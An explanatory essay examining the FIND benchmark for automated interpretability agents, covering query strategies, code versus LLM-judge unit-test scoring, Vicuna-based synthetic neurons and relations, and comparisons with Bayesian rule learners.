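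Current models still choose measurements poorly in a similar task. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol a function of three inputs with a narrow peak hidden in one of them. The peak covered 7% of that input's range, equivalent to an interval of about 18 units in FIND. Each agent started with four measurements outside the peak, then proposed equations and chose two new measurements in each of 12 rounds. By the same formula as above, random choices would reach the peak in 82% of trials. Sonnet 5.5 reached it in 19 of 32 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. A rule that always measured the middle of the widest unexplored gap reached it in all 32.

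Cang traces this to how the agents chose their measurements. The software ranked the proposed equations by fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, and smooth curves without a peak ranked highest. These curves differed mainly near one end of the range and hardly at all where the peak was. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring close to where they differed most and used its queries to separate nearly identical curves. Sonnet 5.5 explored more widely but mostly chose whole numbers. It reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between two whole numbers.

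In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 took measurements inside the peak in 32, and it found the correct equation in 11 of those. It succeeded in all ten trials where it measured at least three positions inside the peak, in one of the five with two positions, and in none of the 17 with one.

The same models might well do better on FIND. Cang's agents were not told that part of the range might behave differently, and they had only 24 new measurements. An agent on FIND is told this and can send dozens of inputs at once. Whole-number queries would also work on FIND, since its shortest interval is five units long. Still, Cang's agents were far stronger models than 2023's GPT-4, and they missed the peak because of where they took measurements.

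Choosing queries where the leading hypotheses disagree is often a good strategy. *LLM-ACES* (2026) uses it to find equations for systems that change over time, and recovered the correct form of 26 out of 30. When the researchers used uniformly random queries instead, the number fell to 23 and typical errors were the highest of any version they tried. The strategy works when one of the candidates is close to the truth, because the disagreement then shows where to test it. In Cang's task, every leading candidate left out the peak, so they all agreed in the region where they were wrong. An agent looking for a corrupted interval has the same problem until a query lands in it, so it does better to spread its early queries evenly and compare hypotheses afterwards.

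## FIND's string functions and the two ways of scoring them

FIND's 1,000 string functions take a piece of text and return another. They have no noise or corrupted intervals, so the interpreter only has to work out which operations a function applies and in what order. It must give both a description in words and Python code, and Schwettmann and colleagues score the two separately. GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its descriptions of the same functions.

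### Operations that hide other operations

Atomic functions make up 30% of the set. Most are everyday text operations, such as reversing a string, putting it in capitals or replacing one letter with another. A few come from Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that modelled how people make analogies. Its puzzles ask, for example, how another string should change if "abc" changes to "abd". FIND turns this into an operation called "shift last", which moves the final letter one place forward in the alphabet, so "apple" becomes "applf". (The paper's list of examples has "appld", apparently a slip, since its definition and its composed example both move the letter forward.)

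The other 70% are compositions, g(f(x)), where the second operation acts on the output of the first. If a function shifts the last letter and then reverses the string, "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa". In the opposite order, "apple" becomes "elppa" and then "elppb". The generator leaves out pairs that undo each other, such as reversing twice.

One of the paper's example functions reverses its input and then replaces every "a" with "b". In an invented run, the interpreter first tries "apple" and gets "elppb", which fits "reverse, then shift the last letter" because the final "a" has become "b". The next query, "stone", rules this out by returning "enots", a plain reversal, instead of "enott". The obvious explanation for the difference is the "a" in "apple". The interpreter tries "banana" and gets "bnbnbb", which shows that the function changes every "a", wherever it appears. Finally,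 "Anna" returns "bnnA", so capital letters are exempt. The interpreter can now answer "reverses the text and changes each lowercase a to b", with the code x[::-1].replace("a", "b").

If it had begun with "stone", "hello" and "river", it would have seen three reversals and might have stopped there, because the replacement doesn't affect words without an "a". If the replaced letter were "q", most everyday words wouldn't reveal it. A single query with all 26 letters would expose any such replacement, but the letters would need to be scrambled to distinguish this function from "reverse, then shift last". In alphabetical order, both functions would give output ending in "cbb".

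Some other details cannot be learned from any query. Reversing the text and replacing a letter give the same result in either order, so the interpreter cannot know which came first. If a function converts the text to capitals and then replaces lowercase "a", the second operation has nothing to replace, and the function is identical to one that only converts to capitals. The rule against pairs that undo each other does not exclude this case. As with the numeric compositions, these details do not affect the score when it depends only on outputs.

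### Exact matches on ten strings

Schwettmann and colleagues score the code by running it and the true function on ten test strings and checking whether the outputs are identical. Numeric code can pass with a moderate error, but an output string with one wrong letter counts as entirely wrong. GPT-4's scores of 33% on numeric functions and 23% on string functions are therefore not a fair comparison.

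The paper leaves unclear whether a program must match all ten strings to succeed or earns a tenth of a point for each match. For example, if an interpreter misses the replacement of "a" and three of the ten strings contain no "a", its program would earn 0 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second.

Either way, 0.23 is low, because an interpreter that solved every atomic function and no compositions would score at least 0.30. Schwettmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 usually found complex functions harder than atomic ones, so it presumably solved only a small share of the compositions.

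The instructions may have lowered GPT-4's score, since they ask for code that "approximates the behavior of the function", but an approximation earns no points. GPT-4 also could not run its code to check it. With "shift last", for example, a program could change a final "z" to "a", leave it alone or replace it with a punctuation mark, and an interpreter that never queried a word ending in "z" would have to guess which is correct.

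### The unit test and its judge

Schwettmann and colleagues score descriptions with what they call a unit test. A language model judge sees the interpreter's description and three input-output pairs, but not the function itself. One pair comes from the true function. The other two, the distractors, come from randomly chosen functions of the same type, which here means other string functions. The judge picks the pair that best fits the description, and repeats this for ten different sets of three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

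The judge is a version of Vicuna-13B, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA. Schwettmann and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every string function and synthetic neural module in FIND from its code. They built 30,000 practice unit tests from these descriptions, divided evenly among string functions and the two kinds of neural module, and fine-tuned Vicuna to pick the right pair. They chose Vicuna over GPT-4 as the judge because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI might retire the version they had used, which would make the scores impossible to reproduce.

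They then gave several judges the correct descriptions. A perfect judge should pick the true example nearly every time.

| Type of function | Vicuna-13B before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 34.5% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Concept modules | 39.0% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Factual relations | 40.0% | 88.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |

Fine-tuning raised Vicuna from near chance to the best result for every type of function. However, its training covered all the functions it was later tested on, so these figures don't show how well it would judge a new function. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions Vicuna was trained on, which may have made Vicuna better at reading GPT-4's answers than those of other interpreters.

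Strings were the hardest category for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the fine-tuned judge. To check a pair, the judge has to apply the description to the input letter by letter, and language models of the time were often bad at this. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), models proposed good rules for sets of examples but failed to apply their own rules to new examples. On one set with recursive rules, accuracy fell from more than 80% to almost zero. Choosing among three finished outputs is easier than producing one, but GPT-3.5, given the correct description, still chose wrongly in about a third of the string tests.

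Some mistakes may also be unavoidable. The pair "stone" and "enots" fits the description "reverses the text" even when it is a distractor from the function that also replaces "a", because "stone" contains no "a".

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the judge with people. Three crowd workers took each unit test for GPT-4's descriptions of 25 concept modules and 25 factual relations. The workers' scores averaged 0.708 for the concepts and 0.700 for the relations, and the judge's averaged 0.660 and 0.715. Across functions, the two sets of scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90 for the concepts and 0.89 for the relations. This is good agreement, but the comparison left out string functions because they might have required expertise or software that the workers lacked. Nobody has shown that people would agree with the judge on string functions, where the two ways of scoring differ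 so much.

### How a vague description wins

The gap is large for both GPT models. The last column of the next table adjusts the unit-test scores for guessing. This adjustment, which is not part of FIND, assumes that the judge picks at random whenever it can't identify the answer, so a score s becomes (s − 1/3) / (2/3).

| Interpreter | Code | Unit test | Unit test adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
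| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Guessing fully explains the Llama-2 scores but only a small part of GPT-4's. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the gap to the unit test's greater tolerance for vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. The test is this tolerant because its distractors are chosen at random.

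Take the function that shifts the last letter and then reverses, and suppose the interpreter answers "reverses the text". Code for this answer is wrong for every ordinary word, because the first letter of the output is always off by one. It would score 0 out of 10. In the unit test, the judge might see these three pairs:

- "apple" and "flppa"
- "stone" and "STONE"
- "river" and "rives"

The judge picks the first because it is much closer to a reversal than the others, though not an exact one, so the description passes. A vaguer description, such as "Does something to the order of the letters", would probably pass too.

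A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose a description captures only one feature of a function, and a pair from another random function has the same feature with probability q. The judge is right whenever neither distractor has it, and otherwise guesses among the pairs that do. Its expected score is

(1 − q)² + q(1 − q) + q²/3 = 1 − q + q²/3.

If one in five other functions shares the feature, this comes to 0.81. GPT-4's score of 0.82 is therefore compatible with descriptions that typically name one operation correctly and miss the other. But GPT-4 may also have described some functions correctly and then made mistakes in the code, and the published averages don't separate these two kinds of error. One way to separate them would be to have a second model write code from the description alone and run that code.

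Scores for labels on real neurons have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. Recall, a common score, is the share of inputs strongly activating the neuron that the label fits. The label "animal" gets perfect recall, just like "pet", because every pet is an animal. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct labels too broad or too narrow, and only five reliably dropped in both cases. Several of the others penalized an overly broad label when the neuron responded to more than about a tenth of the inputs, but not when it responded rarely. When a concept is rare, few randomly chosen inputs fit the broad label without fitting the correct one. FIND's random distractors have the same problem, because few of them fit the vague description without fitting the true function.

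Testers can choose harder distractors. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes this problem in converting ordinary questions to multiple choice. When the wrong options came from other questions, a question about a European country could have three that weren't places at all. The researchers then had a language model write plausible wrong answers. Testers wouldn't need a language model to do this for FIND's string functions. If the true function replaces "a" with "b" and then capitalises, the pair "apple" and "APPLE" is a good distractor, because a judge given only the description "puts the text in capitals" would choose "APPLE" over the true output, "BPPLE".

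### Why not compare the descriptions directly?

A model could instead compare the interpreter's description with the correct one. Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and rejected it because GPT-4 overlooked small differences. For example, it treated "related to road transportation" and "related to transportation" as the same function, and it rated "maps countries to capitals" as very similar to the same rule with an exception for South America.

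FIND considers the unit test more sensitive because testers can design examples to bring out a particular difference. Well-chosen examples can do this, but random distractors seldom will. If the true concept is road transport and the judge must choose between "bus", "skiing" and "GPU", it will pick "bus" with either description. The choice distinguishes the descriptions only when a distractor is something like "boat".

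Stronger models have not removed the difficulty, because researchers still use judges to choose from a short list. In Haklay and colleagues' 2026 study of real circuits, GPT-5 matched the agent's explanation of a component to one of the human experts' descriptions for that circuit, of which there were between two and seven. A vague explanation could succeed by being closer to the right description than to the others, and with only two descriptions, a guess would be right half the time.

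### The case for each score

A judge's weaknesses can't affect the code score, because it doesn't use a judge. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models discover rules, calls this a major advantage of hypotheses in a formal language, since anyone can apply them directly and know that the result follows from the rule. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the strict test of GPT-4's neuron labels, ends by questioning whether natural language is a good medium for explanations.

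For string functions, the code score is the better guide to whether an interpreter found the whole rule. Its main fault is that an interpreter that understood both operations but mishandled a final "z" gets the same score as one that understood nothing. Reporting the average share of matching strings alongside the share of functions for which all ten strings match would partly fix this.

The unit test gives credit for partial understanding, since an incomplete description is still of some use if it lets a reader tell the function's behaviour from unrelated behaviour. It also works for functions that no short program can reproduce, such as one that measures how strongly a word is associated with road transport. The unit test is the only score for FIND's neural modules.

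## FIND's synthetic neurons and factual relations

FIND's other 275 functions are defined by written rules instead of formulas. Schwettmann and colleagues give each rule to Vicuna-13B, which follows it when answering the interpreter's queries. They also based their judge on this model. Two hundred of these synthetic neural modules imitate neurons that respond to a concept, such as winter sports. The other 75 imitate larger components that recall facts, such as the capital of a country. These modules look more like parts of a language model than FIND's other functions do, but their ground truth is the least certain because Vicuna applies the rules imperfectly.

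### A neuron made from a prompt

The hidden concepts come from Wikidata, a free database that groups its properties by subject. When the interpreter tries a word, a script puts the word into a fixed prompt, which tells Vicuna to return only 1 if the word is related to the concept and only 0 otherwise. The script doesn't pass on the digit. It looks at the scores, called logits, that Vicuna gave to the two digits before choosing. If z₁ and z₀ are the logits for 1 and 0, then p₁ = exp(z₁), p₀ = exp(z₀), and the function returns

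s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

This is the probability that Vicuna would answer 1 if 0 and 1 were its only options. Dividing the top and bottom by p₁ gives s = 1 / (1 + exp(z₀ − z₁)), so s depends only on the difference between the logits. It is 0.5 when the logits are equal, 0.98 when z₁ is larger by 4, and 0.02 when z₁ is smaller by 4. Outputs therefore tend to be close to 0 or 1 unless the logits are nearly equal.

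In FIND, 140 functions each represent a single concept, ranging from "physics" and "food and eating" to "lighthouses" and "the New York Times". Another 60 join two concepts with OR, because many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. For "time and duration OR winter sports", both "hour" and "toboggan" should return high values. An interpreter that has found winter sports has no particular reason to look for a second concept. If half the correct words in the unit test came from each concept, an interpreter that found only winter sports would get that half right and a third of the rest by chance, for a score of 0.67.

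Labelling methods for real networks have the same weakness. *SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that explain a sparse autoencoder feature in a single pass, partly because they don't account for features that respond to several distinct patterns. Its agent considers several explanations at once and tests each one on the model.

### The road transport run

The FIND paper includes one of GPT-4's runs on a synthetic neuron. The hidden concept was "road transport", and GPT-4 tried about two dozen words in four rounds.

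| Round | Words with higher outputs | Words with outputs below 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine |

The first six words GPT-4 tried were everyday nouns that, by luck, included "car". In the second round it tried four emotions and two more vehicles, and the result for "bicycle" suggested transport. The third round compared land, water and rail, with "lion" and "television" as unrelated words. By then its hypothesis was ground vehicles, and in the last round it added a helicopter and a submarine. These were useful because a high output for either would have shown that "ground" was too narrow, a kind of test that most of Wason's students never ran on their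 first guess.

GPT-4 concluded that the function is "selective for ground transportation vehicles" and gave car, bus, motorcycle and scooter as examples. It left out the train, which is a ground vehicle but returned only 0.13. The word "vehicles" is also a guess, because GPT-4 never tried other words related to road transport, such as "motorway", "driver" or "traffic light". Gordon's account of a similar example treats the agent's answer, "road transportation", as if it meant the same as the correct description, "ground transportation", although trains are ground transportation and don't use roads.

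However, even the correct label would not have let anyone predict these outputs. Most people would call cycling a form of road transport, but Vicuna slightly favours 0 for "bicycle". The difference between the logits, z₁ − z₀, is about 3.8 for "car", −1.9 for "train" and −7.8 for "boat", which puts the train roughly halfway between the car and the boat. The function that GPT-4 was querying is Vicuna's response to a prompt containing the phrase "road transport", and the phrase alone does not imply these gradations.

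### How well Vicuna plays the part

Schwettmann and colleagues checked the 140 single-concept functions with words that people had associated with each concept. The ten words for "climate" include humidity, temperature and atmosphere. The functions returned 0.85 on average for words from their own concept's list, and 0.08 for ten words taken at random from the other lists. The paper reports no such check for the 60 OR functions.

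Some concepts are weaker than the average suggests, and these appear in the paper's appendix. The table below shows a few, with road transport for comparison.

| Concept | Average for related words | Average for unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 0.787 | 0.027 |
| Hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| Proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 |
| Lighthouses | 0.493 | 0.010 |
| Art | 0.991 | 0.457 |
| Linguistics | 0.995 | 0.464 |
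| The relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 |

Five of the 140 concepts average below 0.5 on their own related words. For the hiking concept, an interpreter could try several sensible words and get low outputs for most of them, though the few high outputs would stand out because unrelated words return values near zero. "Art" is harder to identify, since Vicuna often gives high values to words from other subjects. The last concept in the table comes from Wikidata's classification scheme. Almost anything is an element of some class, and Vicuna returns high values for most words. "Responds to nearly every word" would describe that function quite well but get only a chance score, because a judge could not use it to choose between three words.

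These cases complicate the claim that FIND's functions have a known ground truth. The formula 3 sin(x) + 20 fixes the output for every x. A synthetic neuron is fully defined only by a prompt together with Vicuna's 13 billion parameters, and nobody can read a rule from those parameters. The researchers do know the concept they put in the prompt, and they use it as the correct answer. Singh and colleagues' modules have a similar gap between the hidden keyphrase and the distances that the embedding model computes.

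An interpreter can be right about a function and get no credit for it, because FIND scores only the exceptions that its creators deliberately added. Schwettmann and colleagues point out that Vicuna might rate men as more closely related to mathematics than women, and they say that a good interpreter should be able to describe such a bias. The functions also depend on Vicuna-13B version 1.1. Anyone can download that model and get the same functions, but replacing it with a newer one would change all 275.

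This matters little for the current unit test, because random distractors seldom require a fine distinction. People given the correct descriptions of 25 of these neurons chose correctly 97.5% of the time. If each distractor came at random from the other 139 single concepts, only about 13% of ten-question tests would include a rail transport word, which could distinguish "road" from "ground". A finer test could have a model predict Vicuna's outputs from the description, as OpenAI did for neurons in GPT-2. An interpreter would then score better if it reported that trains get low outputs and bicycles get intermediate ones.

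The mismatch between Vicuna's behaviour and the label is arguably realistic. A real neuron has no predefined concept, and a short label for it will also leave out gradations and odd cases. But researchers turned to artificial functions to be certain of the answer, and FIND gives up some of that certainty here to get functions that behave more like a network.

### Facts with a region removed

Each relation function prompts Vicuna to return a particular fact about the input. The capitals function, for example, prompts it to return the capital if the input is a country and "undefined" otherwise. FIND has 25 such relations, including gemstone to colour, opera to composer, animal to habitat and river to length. Each also has two corrupted versions, whose prompts add an exception. One corrupted version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and the other does so for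 countries in South America. Schwettmann and colleagues added the exceptions because bias in training data might make a real component behave differently on some inputs.

Vicuna gave the correct fact for 91.2% of inputs in a check with ten inputs per function. An interpreter can mistake the wrong answers, about one in eleven, for deliberate exceptions. Accuracy probably varies widely between relations, since a model of Vicuna's size is likely to know capitals better than the height of each country's tallest skyscraper. Some relations also have more than one right answer, such as the one that returns "another country on its border" when the input is France.

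Some of the corrupted regions are small, as the paper describes them, such as monuments in New York City and personal names beginning with T, but others are large. One function maps heads of state to their countries except when the head of state is a man, which removes most of the people an interpreter would think of. Another maps animals to their habitat except for animals that live on land. An interpreter that tested it with "dog", "lion" and "horse" would see "undefined" three times and might not realise that the function involves habitats. FIND's numeric functions have the same problem when the corruption covers everything outside a short interval.

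The output "undefined" is also ambiguous. If "Norway" gives "Oslo" and both "banana" and "Peru" give "undefined", the interpreter has to recognise that "banana" is outside the function's domain and that "Peru" is an exception within it. The instructions warn that the function may not behave as expected on some inputs, and require the interpreter to describe any such region.

### Exemplars against self-chosen queries

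Schwettmann and colleagues used the neural modules to compare self-chosen queries, exemplars alone, and exemplars followed by further queries. Each function had ten exemplars, two related to it and eight unrelated. They call the exemplars-only setting MILAN, after an earlier method for labelling neurons in vision networks. All scores are from the unit test, where guessing would score 0.33.

| Interpreter | Neurons: own queries | Neurons: exemplars | Neurons: both | Relations: own queries | Relations: exemplars | Relations: both |
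|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For neurons, the exemplars made a very large difference. The paper attributes this to agents starting with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a concept like arachnids or the New York Times. The instructions encouraged them to mix common and obscure words, but GPT-4 still opened the road transport run with "cat", "dog" and "fish". If 1% of the words an agent tends to try would activate a neuron, 25 queries would all miss it 78% of the time. With exemplars and further queries, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding a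 relevant word rather than recognising the concept afterwards.

The two concepts the paper names may also be hard because unrelated words return relatively high values, averaging 0.163 for the New York Times and 0.128 for arachnids, compared with the overall average of 0.08. An agent may see misleading outputs before it finds a real example.

GPT-4 did much better on relations than on neurons when it chose its own queries. The instructions for relations suggest trying places, events and people, and 15 of the 25 relations take a country, city, river or monument as input, so an agent that follows the advice soon tries a relevant input. A successful query also reveals more about a relation than about a neuron. Getting "Paris" for "France" is almost enough to identify the rule, while getting 0.98 for "car" shows only that the concept has something to do with cars.

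Combining exemplars with queries helped GPT-4 most on relations, raising its score from 0.74 with exemplars alone to 0.92. Two examples can easily fit more than one rule. For instance, "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo" fit both "capital" and "largest city", but querying "Australia" would show which is right. On neurons, adding queries left GPT-4's score at 0.89. The queries may still have made its descriptions more precise, but that improvement would rarely change the unit test score.

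Schwettmann and colleagues write that their agents outperformed non-interactive methods, and Gordon repeats this. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the claim holds only when the agents also had the exemplars, and even then GPT-4 only tied on neurons. Without exemplars, GPT-4's agent did much worse than the non-interactive methods on neurons and slightly better on relations. Haklay and colleagues' agent also had no consistent advantage over a single pass. They write that scoring only the final explanation gives an agent no credit for testing its hypothesis on new prompts.

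FIND also supplied the interpreter with exemplars. People who knew each concept wrote the lists, so two relevant words were guaranteed. Nobody can write such a list for a real neuron of unknown function, so researchers have to run the network on a large collection of text and keep whatever activates the neuron most. The 0.89 is best read as GPT-4's score when relevant words have already been found for it.

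Newer agents can do some of this searching themselves. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes sparse autoencoder features, can retrieve stored activating examples from Neuronpedia, an online database of such features. It can also insert each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, to see which tokens activate the feature. This way, the agent does not have to guess which words to test. The search would miss a feature that responds only to a longer phrase, though the agent can change the template and the surrounding text.

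A more basic problem with Llama-2 was that it often invented outputs. In one run, where the hidden concept was "journalism", the 13-billion-parameter version made up four values, including one for "dog", and concluded from them that the function was selective for physical objects. The researchers tried several prompts to prevent this, and the best one told the model to analyse only outputs that the function had produced. Supplying exemplars raised both Llama-2 models well above chance on neurons, because they then had real outputs to analyse.

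Exemplars did not help the Llama-2 models on relations, but the models scored about 0.46 even when they chose their own queries, better than GPT-3.5's 0.37 and well above chance. The paper doesn't explain this. Most of the relations are about places, so a made-up description about places may often match. If so, part of every interpreter's score on relations may come from guessing the general subject.

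### Why missing the exception cost so little

GPT-4 almost never discovered the corrupted region of a relation, and it usually described the corrupted and intact versions of a function very similarly. Yet its scores were slightly higher on the corrupted relations. Schwettmann and colleagues think GPT-4 probably missed the regions because it tried too few inputs, and that the unit test was not strict enough to lower its scores for missing them.

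Testing too few inputs is a good explanation for failures on the small regions. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tried ten countries at random would miss all of them about 53% of the time. The explanation is less convincing for Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's countries. Ten random choices would miss Asia only about 6% of the time, and an agent that favours famous countries would surely try Japan, China or India. In such cases the agent may well have seen "undefined" and failed to recognise a pattern, perhaps because the function also returns "undefined" for irrelevant inputs.

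The scoring is easier to explain. Each corrupted relation has ten test questions, and only two use an input from the corrupted region. Suppose the interpreter has answered "maps countries to their capitals" and has missed the exception for South America. Its description is correct for the other eight questions. In one of the remaining two, the judge might see these pairs:

- "Peru" and "undefined"
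- "ruby" and "red"
- "Hamlet" and "Shakespeare"

None of them gives a country and its capital, but Peru is at least a country, so the judge can pick the first pair by elimination. This is even easier if the interpreter's description mentions that irrelevant inputs return "undefined". The interpreter could then score 10 out of 10 without knowing that the exception exists. Even if the judge guessed at random on both questions, the expected score would be 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87.

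Elimination explains why the corrupted relations did not score much lower than the intact ones, but not why they scored higher. With only 25 intact relations to compare, a slight difference could easily be due to chance.

Schwettmann and colleagues propose including more test examples from the corrupted region when testing whether an interpreter can find it. If five of the ten questions came from that region and the judge guessed on all five, an interpreter that missed the exception would score about 0.67. But extra questions would not help if the judge could still answer them by elimination. The distractors would have to change too, and the obvious one to add is the pair "Peru" and "Lima". A judge that knew only "maps countries to their capitals" would choose it and be wrong, while a description that mentioned South America would lead the judge to the right pair.

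## Programs, formal languages and equations compared with Bayesian inference

An agent that fails on a FIND function may have misread its evidence or had too little evidence for anyone to find the rule, and FIND's scores don't show which. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, made these causes easier to tell apart by giving the same data to a language model, mainly GPT-4o, and to a program that does Bayesian inference. Their suite contains 100 programs that transform lists of numbers, 46 artificial languages, and an equation from economics with hidden weights. None of these functions has noise.

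### What a query returns

In each round, the interpreter can submit a new input, submit an input with the output it expects and learn whether it is right, or stop and state the rule.

The list programs come from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024), which used them to study how people learn rules. One program returns the third element of a list, so [61, 45, 74, 27, 64] gives [74]. A harder one returns elements 3, 2 and 1, then the number 4, then elements 5 and 7, and about half the people who tried it never found the rule. Across all 100 programs, people predicted 52% of the outputs correctly. A query returns the whole output list, so one answer can rule out many candidates.

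A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule. The language AⁿBⁿ, for example, contains strings of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AB and AABB. The interpreter can query any string it chooses to learn whether it belongs to the language. The random exemplars all belong, so only queries can provide negative examples, such as AAB.

The equation gives the utility, or value to a buyer, of a basket of goods:

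U = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + … )^(1/r).

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i and aᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and r controls how easily one good can substitute for another. The interpreter must find the weights and r by submitting two baskets at a time and learning only which has the higher utility U.

Such answers carry little information. With four goods, weights that are positive multiples of 0.1, and r between 0.1 and 0.9 in steps of 0.1, there are 756 possible equations. Telling them apart takes at least ten comparisons, even if each one splits the candidates evenly. Random comparisons do much worse. In about one in eight, one basket contains more of every good, so every possible set of weights gives the same answer. An interpreter that chooses its own baskets can avoid this. For example, comparing (20, 10, 10, 10) with (10, 10, 20, 10) shows whether the first or the third good has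 the larger weight.

For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o compares the interpreter's description with the true definition and scores it out of 10. Schwettmann and colleagues had rejected this kind of direct comparison for FIND because GPT-4 overlooked small differences. The equations don't need a judge because their score is 1 minus the root mean squared error of the estimated weights and r.

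### The Bayesian reference learner

A Bayesian learner gives every candidate rule a prior weight, which is higher for simpler rules, and updates the weights as data arrive. For a noiseless program, the data only eliminate candidates. (The learner for programs allows for a little noise, which softens this.)

For languages, the data can also change the relative weights of rules that fit equally well. The learner multiplies each rule's prior weight by the probability that the rule would produce the observed strings. For example, AⁿBⁿ is narrower than the rule "some As followed by some Bs". If each rule produces all its strings with equal probability and uses at most ten of each letter, the narrow rule has 10 possible strings and the broad rule has 100. Three randomly produced strings, each with equal numbers of As and Bs, fit both rules but are 1,000 (10³) times more probable under the narrow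 one. Even if the broad rule began ten times more probable, the narrow rule would now be 100 times more probable. A learner can therefore reject an overly broad rule without seeing a negative example. This argument doesn't apply when the interpreter picks the strings itself and asks whether they belong to the language, because the answer for a string like AABB is "yes" under both rules.

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built the learner that Geng and colleagues use for languages. Its candidates are small programs made from basic operations such as joining strings and flipping a coin. Its program for AⁿBⁿ writes an A and a B, then flips a coin to decide whether to insert another such string between them. No computer can evaluate every possible program, so the learner searches at random and keeps the best candidates it finds. Rule and colleagues' learner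 for list programs also searches at random. The learner for equations estimates the weights and r from the comparisons.

If one of these learners finds the rule from 50 examples, 50 examples were enough for a learner with suitable expectations. FIND has no such learner for comparison, so nobody can say how much of GPT-4's failure there came from a lack of evidence.

Geng and colleagues call the Bayesian learners optimal, assuming that the true rule is among the candidates and the prior is suitable. In practice, their scores are not an upper limit. With very few examples, GPT-4o scored higher on both programs and languages, perhaps because its training had given it better initial guesses. The program learner is also weak at recursion. In Rule and colleagues' tests, it found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97.0% of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems, such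 as reversing a list or adding up its elements, in only 34.4%. Rule and colleagues had also chosen most of the problems to suit the kinds of reasoning built into the learner. If GPT-4o scores below a Bayesian learner, that is good evidence that it wasted information, but matching the learner would not show that it had used all the information available.

### Random examples and self-chosen queries

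GPT-4o first received 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 random examples and had to state the rule without making any queries. On all three kinds of function, its score levelled off at about 10 examples, while the Bayesian learner kept improving. The growing gap was statistically significant in each case, but the significance tests used three repeated runs as the sample, so they show that the result is repeatable on these functions, not that it would hold for others.

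In the second experiment, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and then had 5, 10, 20 or 50 rounds to query the function. Its score kept rising with more rounds on all three kinds of function. Extra examples alone cannot explain this, since GPT-4o had gained little from random examples after the first 10.

In one run, GPT-4o used queries to learn a language whose strings have some As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. It tried ABBBCCCC and ABCCCC, learned that neither belonged, and concluded that the letters had to be in these proportions. It then confirmed the rule with ABCC. Random examples could never have included the two rejected strings. Tests like these also helped people on Wason's task. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), students who ran more tests that contradicted their own hypothesis found the rule earlier and more often.

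The improvement could have come from better data or from the process of collecting them. To separate these, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the examples from its earlier queries as a ready-made list, following a design that Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis used in experiments on human learning. On all three kinds of function, GPT-4o scored lower with this list than when it had made the queries itself, so part of the benefit came from what it did while collecting the examples. The examples were also not consistently more informative than random ones for the Bayesian learners.

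Choosing a query may help because the interpreter has a particular hypothesis in mind when the answer arrives. But the control removed more than the choice of queries. During the original runs, GPT-4o could stop once every five queries to write down its current thinking, and the replayed list left these notes out. Some of the lost benefit may therefore have come from the notes. Geng and colleagues also compared four kinds of notes, and their results suggest that this matters:

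| Function type | No notes | Description of the current hypothesis | Hypothesis as a Python program | Free analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 43.4 | 47.6 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| Languages | 24.1 | 28.6 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Equations | 34.8 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 38.0 |

GPT-4o chose its own queries in every column, yet free analysis raised its score by 7.4 points on programs and 10.6 on languages. A fairer control would let the model write an analysis after every five replayed examples. If it still scored lower than when it chose its own queries, the choice of queries would be the more likely cause.

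Writing the hypothesis in Python more than halved GPT-4o's score on programs, which is surprising because the hidden functions are programs. Geng and colleagues don't describe running this code on the earlier examples, so writing it may have led the model to stick with a wrong rule without revealing the mistake.

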